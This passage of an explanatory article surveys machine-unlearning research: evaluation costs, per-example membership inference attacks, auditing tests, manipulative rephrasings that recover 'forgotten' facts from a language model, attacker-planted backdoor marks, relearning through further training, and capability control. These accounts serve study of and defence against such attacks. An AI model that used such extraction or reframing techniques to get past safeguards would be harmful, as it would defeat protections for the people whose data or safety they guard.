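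The paper also tested the field's most common shortcut, which is to compare accuracy on the forget set. Retrained models got 85.6% of those photographs right, compared with 93.6% after plain fine-tuning on the retain set. The shortcut correctly showed a failure in this case, but it was misleading elsewhere, since several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting quality. Accuracy is only the share of images for which the top answer is right, so two models can both score 86% while differing in which images they get right and how confident they are. The tug of war score has the same weakness because it consists entirely of accuracy gaps.

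### The cost of checking

A reliable test of forgetting requires many models. The table shows how many the researchers had to train from scratch to get 20 estimates of forgetting quality, each based on 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models.

| Way of running the evaluation | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Random draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
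| Same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, as in the competition | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three gave similar scores and the same ranking. The one that needed the least compute, which the competition had used with 512 models and a single estimate, gave too low a score to one entry that added no random noise of its own.

Even the version of the test that needs the least computation requires training a thousand models, while unlearning is meant to avoid retraining one. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledged that if checking takes much more computation than retraining, it defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. One possible solution is to test an algorithm thoroughly once and then reuse it, but that requires good evidence that it will behave the same way on new data. Their results on handwritten characters were mixed, and they tested only two datasets,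 one network design and one training procedure. It therefore remains doubtful that approximate unlearning saves computation once testing is included, at least for models small enough to retrain.

### One attack per example

The competition scored each photograph separately, while most unlearning papers used one attack for all examples. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov, Triantafillou and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, measured how much difference this makes. The paper appeared in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning.

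The simple attack, taken from the SCRUB paper, uses a single classifier for all images. The stronger attack builds a separate rule for each image, based on how other models behave after forgetting that image and when they have never seen it. For example, an easy image might get 99% confidence either way, while a hard one gets 30% from models that never saw it and 60% from models that have "forgotten" it. A single cut-off for both images would miss the trace left by the hard one.

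The researchers trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images, for 10,240 unlearned models per method. Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB or L1-sparse, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The per-example attack beat chance by two to three times as much.

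So SCRUB did reduce the leakage, but by less than the older test had indicated. The older test did rank the methods in a similar order, so it may still be good enough for a rough comparison.

Averages again hid the worst cases, since every method left some images easier to identify after unlearning than before. More surprisingly, unlearning also made many retained examples more vulnerable to the attack. NegGrad+ did this to nearly 70% of the retained examples tested, and SCRUB and L1-sparse to more than half. Hayes and colleagues think this is probably because these methods train further on the retained data, so the model fits it even more closely. One person's deletion request can therefore reduce other people's privacy, and researchers had rarely looked for this effect.

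They found much the same in Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, which were random strings, fake personal details and false answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time with two basic methods. For the personal details and false answers, the per-example attack stayed at around 80% or higher throughout.

The random strings behaved differently. After two passes of fine-tuning on the remaining data, they were hard to tell from unseen strings, but by the tenth pass the attack was as successful as before unlearning, because the model had become unnaturally bad at them. SCRUB's rewinding step is meant to prevent this, but it picks one stopping point for the whole forget set, and different examples need different ones. The researchers tried dropping each string from the process once it seemed forgotten, but the model kept getting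 worse at the dropped strings, and the attack still succeeded over 75% of the time.

The stronger attack assumes an attacker who knows the training method and has access to similar data, and few real attackers would have both. Hayes and colleagues defend this as the right assumption when nobody has specified whom the method should protect against. Their image networks were weak by current standards, with 73% accuracy on test images, and the language test used only 20 models of each kind. The attack could also be made stronger, so the true leakage may be higher than they measured. It assumes that each image's outputs follow a bell curve, and for one image where they did not, it scored 50.1% while a more flexible version scored 55.6%.

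### A test with three models

A strict comparison can also fail a model that has nothing to forget, and in June 2026 Google Research proposed a way around this problem. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) gives the example of two models trained from scratch without the deleted data but with different batch sizes. Their outputs differ slightly, so a test that looks for any difference reports a failure.

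Ribero, Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton instead compare the outputs of the unlearned model, a retrained model and the original. The unlearned model fails if its outputs are closer to the original's than to the retrained model's. Triantafillou is not an author, but Ribero thanks her for feedback.

The test can measure closeness in several ways and chooses among them automatically. One measure, the hockey-stick divergence, is the smallest δ that satisfies one of the two inequalities in the definition above for a given ε. It can therefore ignore differences below a preset limit.

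In their experiments, even the safely retrained models failed the usual two-sample test, but they passed the new one. Of the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, all failed. Ribero warns that this is not a ranking, because the team used simplified versions of all these methods. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, notes that the test has not yet been validated on large language models.

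A model could also pass the test while leaking a good deal, because it only has to be slightly nearer to the retrained model than to the original. The test still requires a retrained model. Its most striking reduction in sample size, from the millions an earlier tool needed to a few thousand, came from an audit of differential privacy, not of unlearning.

### Asking a language model again

For language models there is a more direct question, which is whether someone can still get the information out. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research publicised the work on 30 November under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

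They taught a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, facts about 200 invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods. Two of these change only what goes into the model alongside the question. They did badly even with 2 authors to forget, and worse as the number grew to 20. The researchers further tested the other four, which change the model itself. A second language model rewrote each of 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight manipulative or indirect styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model judged whether the answers revealed the facts.

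In the table, forget quality measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one on ordinary questions, where 1 is the best score. Recovery is the share of answers that the judge counted as leaks.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO: penalises the forgotten answers | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO: a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO: also rewards plausible alternatives | 0.919 | 75.3 |
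| RMU: disrupts the model's internal representation of the facts | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly on the standard measure, yet recovery was only about 13 points lower than with no unlearning. Results also ranged from 45% to 95% depending on the style of question. Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced leaks only 3% of the time, but the researchers counted leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, which may miss correct answers in another script.

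The recovery figures probably overstate what the model remembered. The judge counted an answer as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who checked ten answers found that the judge was wrong about three, including two false statements it had counted as leaks. Some correct answers may also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the model says that an author called Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model not trained on anything about him could well give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues compare recovery with the original model, which cannot show how much of it is guesswork. To measure that, they would need to put the same questions to a retrained model, which is the comparison Triantafillou's definition is based on.

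## What does she think unlearning can and cannot achieve?

Triantafillou thinks researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems, which makes it hard to tell when a method has worked. She and five co-authors set out this view in April 2026 in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They define untraining as removing what a model gained from particular examples, and unlearning as removing the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent.

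When a patient withdraws a scan, the hospital needs untraining. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop writing insults needs unlearning, even after collecting 1,000 sample insults from its training data. Untraining would remove only the effect of those 1,000 samples, and the chatbot could still write many other insults.

### Two reference models

Each goal has its own standard of success. As in the competition's definition, A is the training procedure, D is the training data and S is the forget set. S_full is the set of all examples in D that show the unwanted behaviour, and S may contain only some of them.

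Untraining aims to match A(D∖S)

Unlearning aims to match A(D∖S_full)

If the chatbot's training data contain 50,000 insults, the first reference model was still trained on 49,000 of them and the second on none. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

Triantafillou and her co-authors illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, in which the forget set is two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because it can learn from the many circles that remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets the other shapes right. The example assumes that a model that has never seen a circle or a star would fail on them.

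The memorization score accounts for part of this difference, since it measures an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example. The researchers combine it with an existing measure, cross-influence, for the effect of one example i on another example j:

cross-influence = P(correct on j after training with i) − P(correct on j after training without i)

If a model gets photograph j right 90% of the time when photograph i is in the training data and 70% of the time when it is not, the cross-influence of i on j is 0.2. Untraining an example with low memorization and cross-influence scores changes almost nothing. If only its memorization score is high, the model gets worse on that example alone, and if both scores are high, it gets worse on other examples too. Untraining and unlearning therefore differ most for ordinary, unmemorized examples, because untraining them barely changes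 the model, while unlearning the concept behind them requires a large change.

Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. Membership inference attacks, which look for signs that a model was trained on an example, suit untraining but are a poor test of unlearning. The chatbot could pass this test for all 1,000 insults in the forget set and still write insults it learned from the other 49,000. To check for unlearning, the developer has to test the chatbot's behaviour on examples outside the forget set.

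Triantafillou and her co-authors suggest that methods for learning from few examples, the subject of her doctoral work, might inspire better unlearning methods. Both problems require generalising from a small sample: few-shot learning to a new concept, and unlearning to everything that should be removed. They list this idea among their open questions, and no method or experiment supports it yet. They also ask how much of S_full a forget set must contain, and when it is better to look for more examples than to rely on the algorithm to generalise.

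### Objections and limits

One objection is that the field already separates "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". The researchers reply that these labels are ambiguous, because they could describe either what the algorithm is given or what the model loses. Removing a few data points may have no effect or may erase a whole concept, and it is unclear which label would then apply.

Another objection is that new terms are unnecessary if each paper states the problem it studies. They answer that shared terms would make results easier to compare. This reply is weaker, since they mainly ask that each paper state its problem precisely.

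They call their definition of unlearning a sketch. In practice, it may be impossible to list all of S_full, and a partial forget set leaves the behaviour ambiguous. Ten pictures of spaniels could stand for spaniels, dogs or pets. The definition also fails for general capabilities that don't come from any definable part of the data. For example, an image model's ability to detect edges may come from many different pictures, so there is no obvious set to leave out.

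### A rival use of the word

In June 2026, Yoon, Jun and No, of Yonsei University in Seoul, made a similar complaint in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, but proposed the opposite naming. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou calls untraining, and call the other goals suppression, editing or alignment, depending on the aim. They were not replying to her paper, but a later version of hers cites theirs as having a similar motivation.

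They also disagree about what it means to remove a behaviour. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a question of policy, because someone has to decide where the behaviour ends. A request to forget bomb-making might cover only detailed instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. Triantafillou and her co-authors instead judge removal by comparison with a model trained without the data in S_full. But deciding what belongs in S_full takes the same kind of judgement, so their definition works best where membership is clear, as with a batch of images that an attacker has altered in the same way, and less well for something as vague as harmful knowledge.

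Yoon and colleagues also show that removing a dataset's influence can require more than making the model refuse the questions in it. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The model must then lose that general improvement too, unless a model retrained without those solutions would also have it. In Triantafillou's terms, this is a case of untraining data with high cross-influence.

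When retraining a large language model for comparison costs too much, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a version saved before the model was trained on the disputed data, and stating what the comparison can't show. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", provided each is tied to a clear guarantee.

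### When only some of the bad data is known

A developer who discovers corrupted training data but finds only part of it needs unlearning in Triantafillou's sense. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, with Triantafillou as the last-named author, studied this case in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025). Retraining on the retain set doesn't solve the problem, because that set still contains the corrupted examples nobody has found.

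The harm those examples do depends on what they have in common. A random wrong label affects little beyond its own image. But if an attacker puts the same small mark on many images and gives them all the same false label, a few that remain can teach the model to respond to the mark.

REM tries to move the corruption into a part of the network that can be thrown away:

1. It adds new neurons to the trained network.
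2. Using only the forget set, it trains the original part to give up the wrong labels, which also damages its accuracy on other images.
3. It repairs the damage by training the enlarged network on all the data, including the corrupted images. Every image passes through the whole original part and a random selection of the new neurons, but all the images in the forget set share one selection. This makes the shared neurons a convenient place to store the corruption. Step 2 continues alongside, to keep the corruption out of the original part.
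4. It deletes the new neurons.

The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in three ways: by assigning random wrong labels, by swapping the labels of two classes, and by adding an attacker's mark. They gave each method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images as its forget set. The table shows averages over all these cases. "Healed" is accuracy on the corrupted images, judged by their true labels, and the combined score is "Healed" multiplied by accuracy on clean test images.

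| Method | Healed (%) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent: raises the loss on the forget set | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

REM's lead was smaller on a second dataset with a different type of network, where it scored 73.3% and gradient ascent scored 67.1%. The older methods also did better on CIFAR-10 when the original model had been trained with example-tied dropout, which gives individual examples their own neurons from the start and later switches them off. With that training, NPO reached 67.1%.

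Schoepf and colleagues call the redirection in step 3 essential, but replacing it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set lowered REM's score only from 73.4% to 69.8%, so much of REM's advantage over NPO must come from the rest of the procedure. One weakness they identify is that an image either uses a new neuron or doesn't. A softer assignment might steer more of the undiscovered corrupted images towards the shared neurons.

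### Why forgotten data can come back

A model can seem to have lost information immediately after unlearning and still retain it. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested whether further training brings that information back. Triantafillou is again the last-named author. Others had seen this happen in language models, where it is hard to tell which examples taught the model a fact, or whether it inferred the fact from other knowledge. The team used small image classifiers, which avoid both problems and were practical to retrain for comparison.

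In the main experiment, they tried to remove 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, the kind a retrained model often gets wrong, from a network trained on CIFAR-10. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to around 50%, close to the retrained model's level. They then trained the networks a little more on the retain set, which contains none of those pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same extra training, so the other networks improved because they had kept information about the deleted pictures, not just because the extra training taught them to recognise unusual aeroplanes.

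SCRUB was among the most vulnerable methods. TAR, which was designed to resist this kind of recovery in language models, gave no extra protection here.

Siddiqui and colleagues link the problem to how little some methods change the network. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned models by squaring the change in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted recovery better.

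They also blended the weights of the two models in different proportions. Blends of the original and retrained models had much lower accuracy than either model, which suggests that the two had learned quite different solutions. Accuracy did not drop this way when they blended the original with SCRUB's model.

As a defence, they propose pushing the weights further from those of the original model. One version adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Another rewards distance from the original model during training. Both resisted recovery much better than the earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

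Later research supports part of this explanation. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also used blended weights and found signs that most approximate methods work differently from retraining. For language models, however, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that total distance cannot distinguish a targeted change from random damage. A better predictor is whether the change affects the weights that matter for the forgotten data more than those that matter for the remaining data.

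Forgotten knowledge does not always return so easily. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a language model forget five topics with a method called JensUn and then retrained it on two of them. The model answered at most 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even perfect removal cannot stop a language model from using information given in a prompt. In 2024, Triantafillou and eight co-authors introduced the term "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge through a prompt. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger but leaves those of cats, stripes and size, a user can explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Retraining from scratch would not prevent this, since the retrained model would still have the concepts of cats and stripes. The researchers concluded that developers also need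 to filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

The danger depends on what the user has to supply. Someone who can already explain a dangerous procedure in full gains less from the model than someone who has only a few harmless-looking pieces and needs the model to combine them.

### Removal and the law

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) applies similar doubts to law and policy. Triantafillou is one of its 37 authors, who come from computer science, law and policy, so no single claim in it can be taken as her own view. Its central distinction is between removing the influence of training data and suppressing unwanted output.

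- **Privacy.** European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though how this applies to trained models is still disputed. Deleting a whole model because one person asks would probably go too far, which is why removing only that person's influence is attractive. But a request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model later says about the person.
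- **Copyright.** A developer can leave every copyrighted picture of Spiderman out of the training data, and the model may still produce something that looks like him, because it generalises from other material.
- **Safety.** A developer can exclude a particular scientific paper on designing viruses. General knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule is harder to remove because it may come from patterns across many documents.

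The copyright example is also a problem for unlearning as Triantafillou defines it, because a model can match one trained without S_full and still produce output that a court or regulator wants to prevent.

Suppression also has limits, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and a filter cannot control what people do with the output. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, but they think it can help in limited ways.

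### Hard limits as a separate goal

By 2026, Triantafillou treated unlearning as one safeguard among several. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that developers should stop relying on alignment to rule out dangerous abilities. Alignment means training a model to follow human intentions and values, and what those require depends on context. People exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would instead set limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal.

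The researchers describe three places to apply such limits:

- **Training data.** Developers can filter out dangerous material, but they have to find nearly all of it, and the model may work out the rest from harmless facts.
- **The model itself.** Unlearning belongs here, along with training a model to refuse. These methods often hide an ability instead of removing it, and further training can bring it back.
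- **The deployed system.** Filters and restrictions on tools can block harmful requests and actions, and some offer firm guarantees. But anyone who can download the model's weights can run it without them.

Because each layer can fail, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three.

They consider the objection that a fully aligned model would not need separate limits, and answer that attackers can reframe their requests. This is a good reason for extra safeguards now, but it shows only that today's models are imperfectly aligned, so it doesn't refute the objection.

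The strongest objection is that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove. Vaccine research and pathogen design both need virology, for example. The researchers concede that perfect removal is difficult, but they argue that making dangerous abilities harder to reach still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. This is a sensible case for imperfect safeguards, but it doesn't justify the absolute limits they set out to defend. For models with public weights, they think the most robust defence is to control what goes into the training data.
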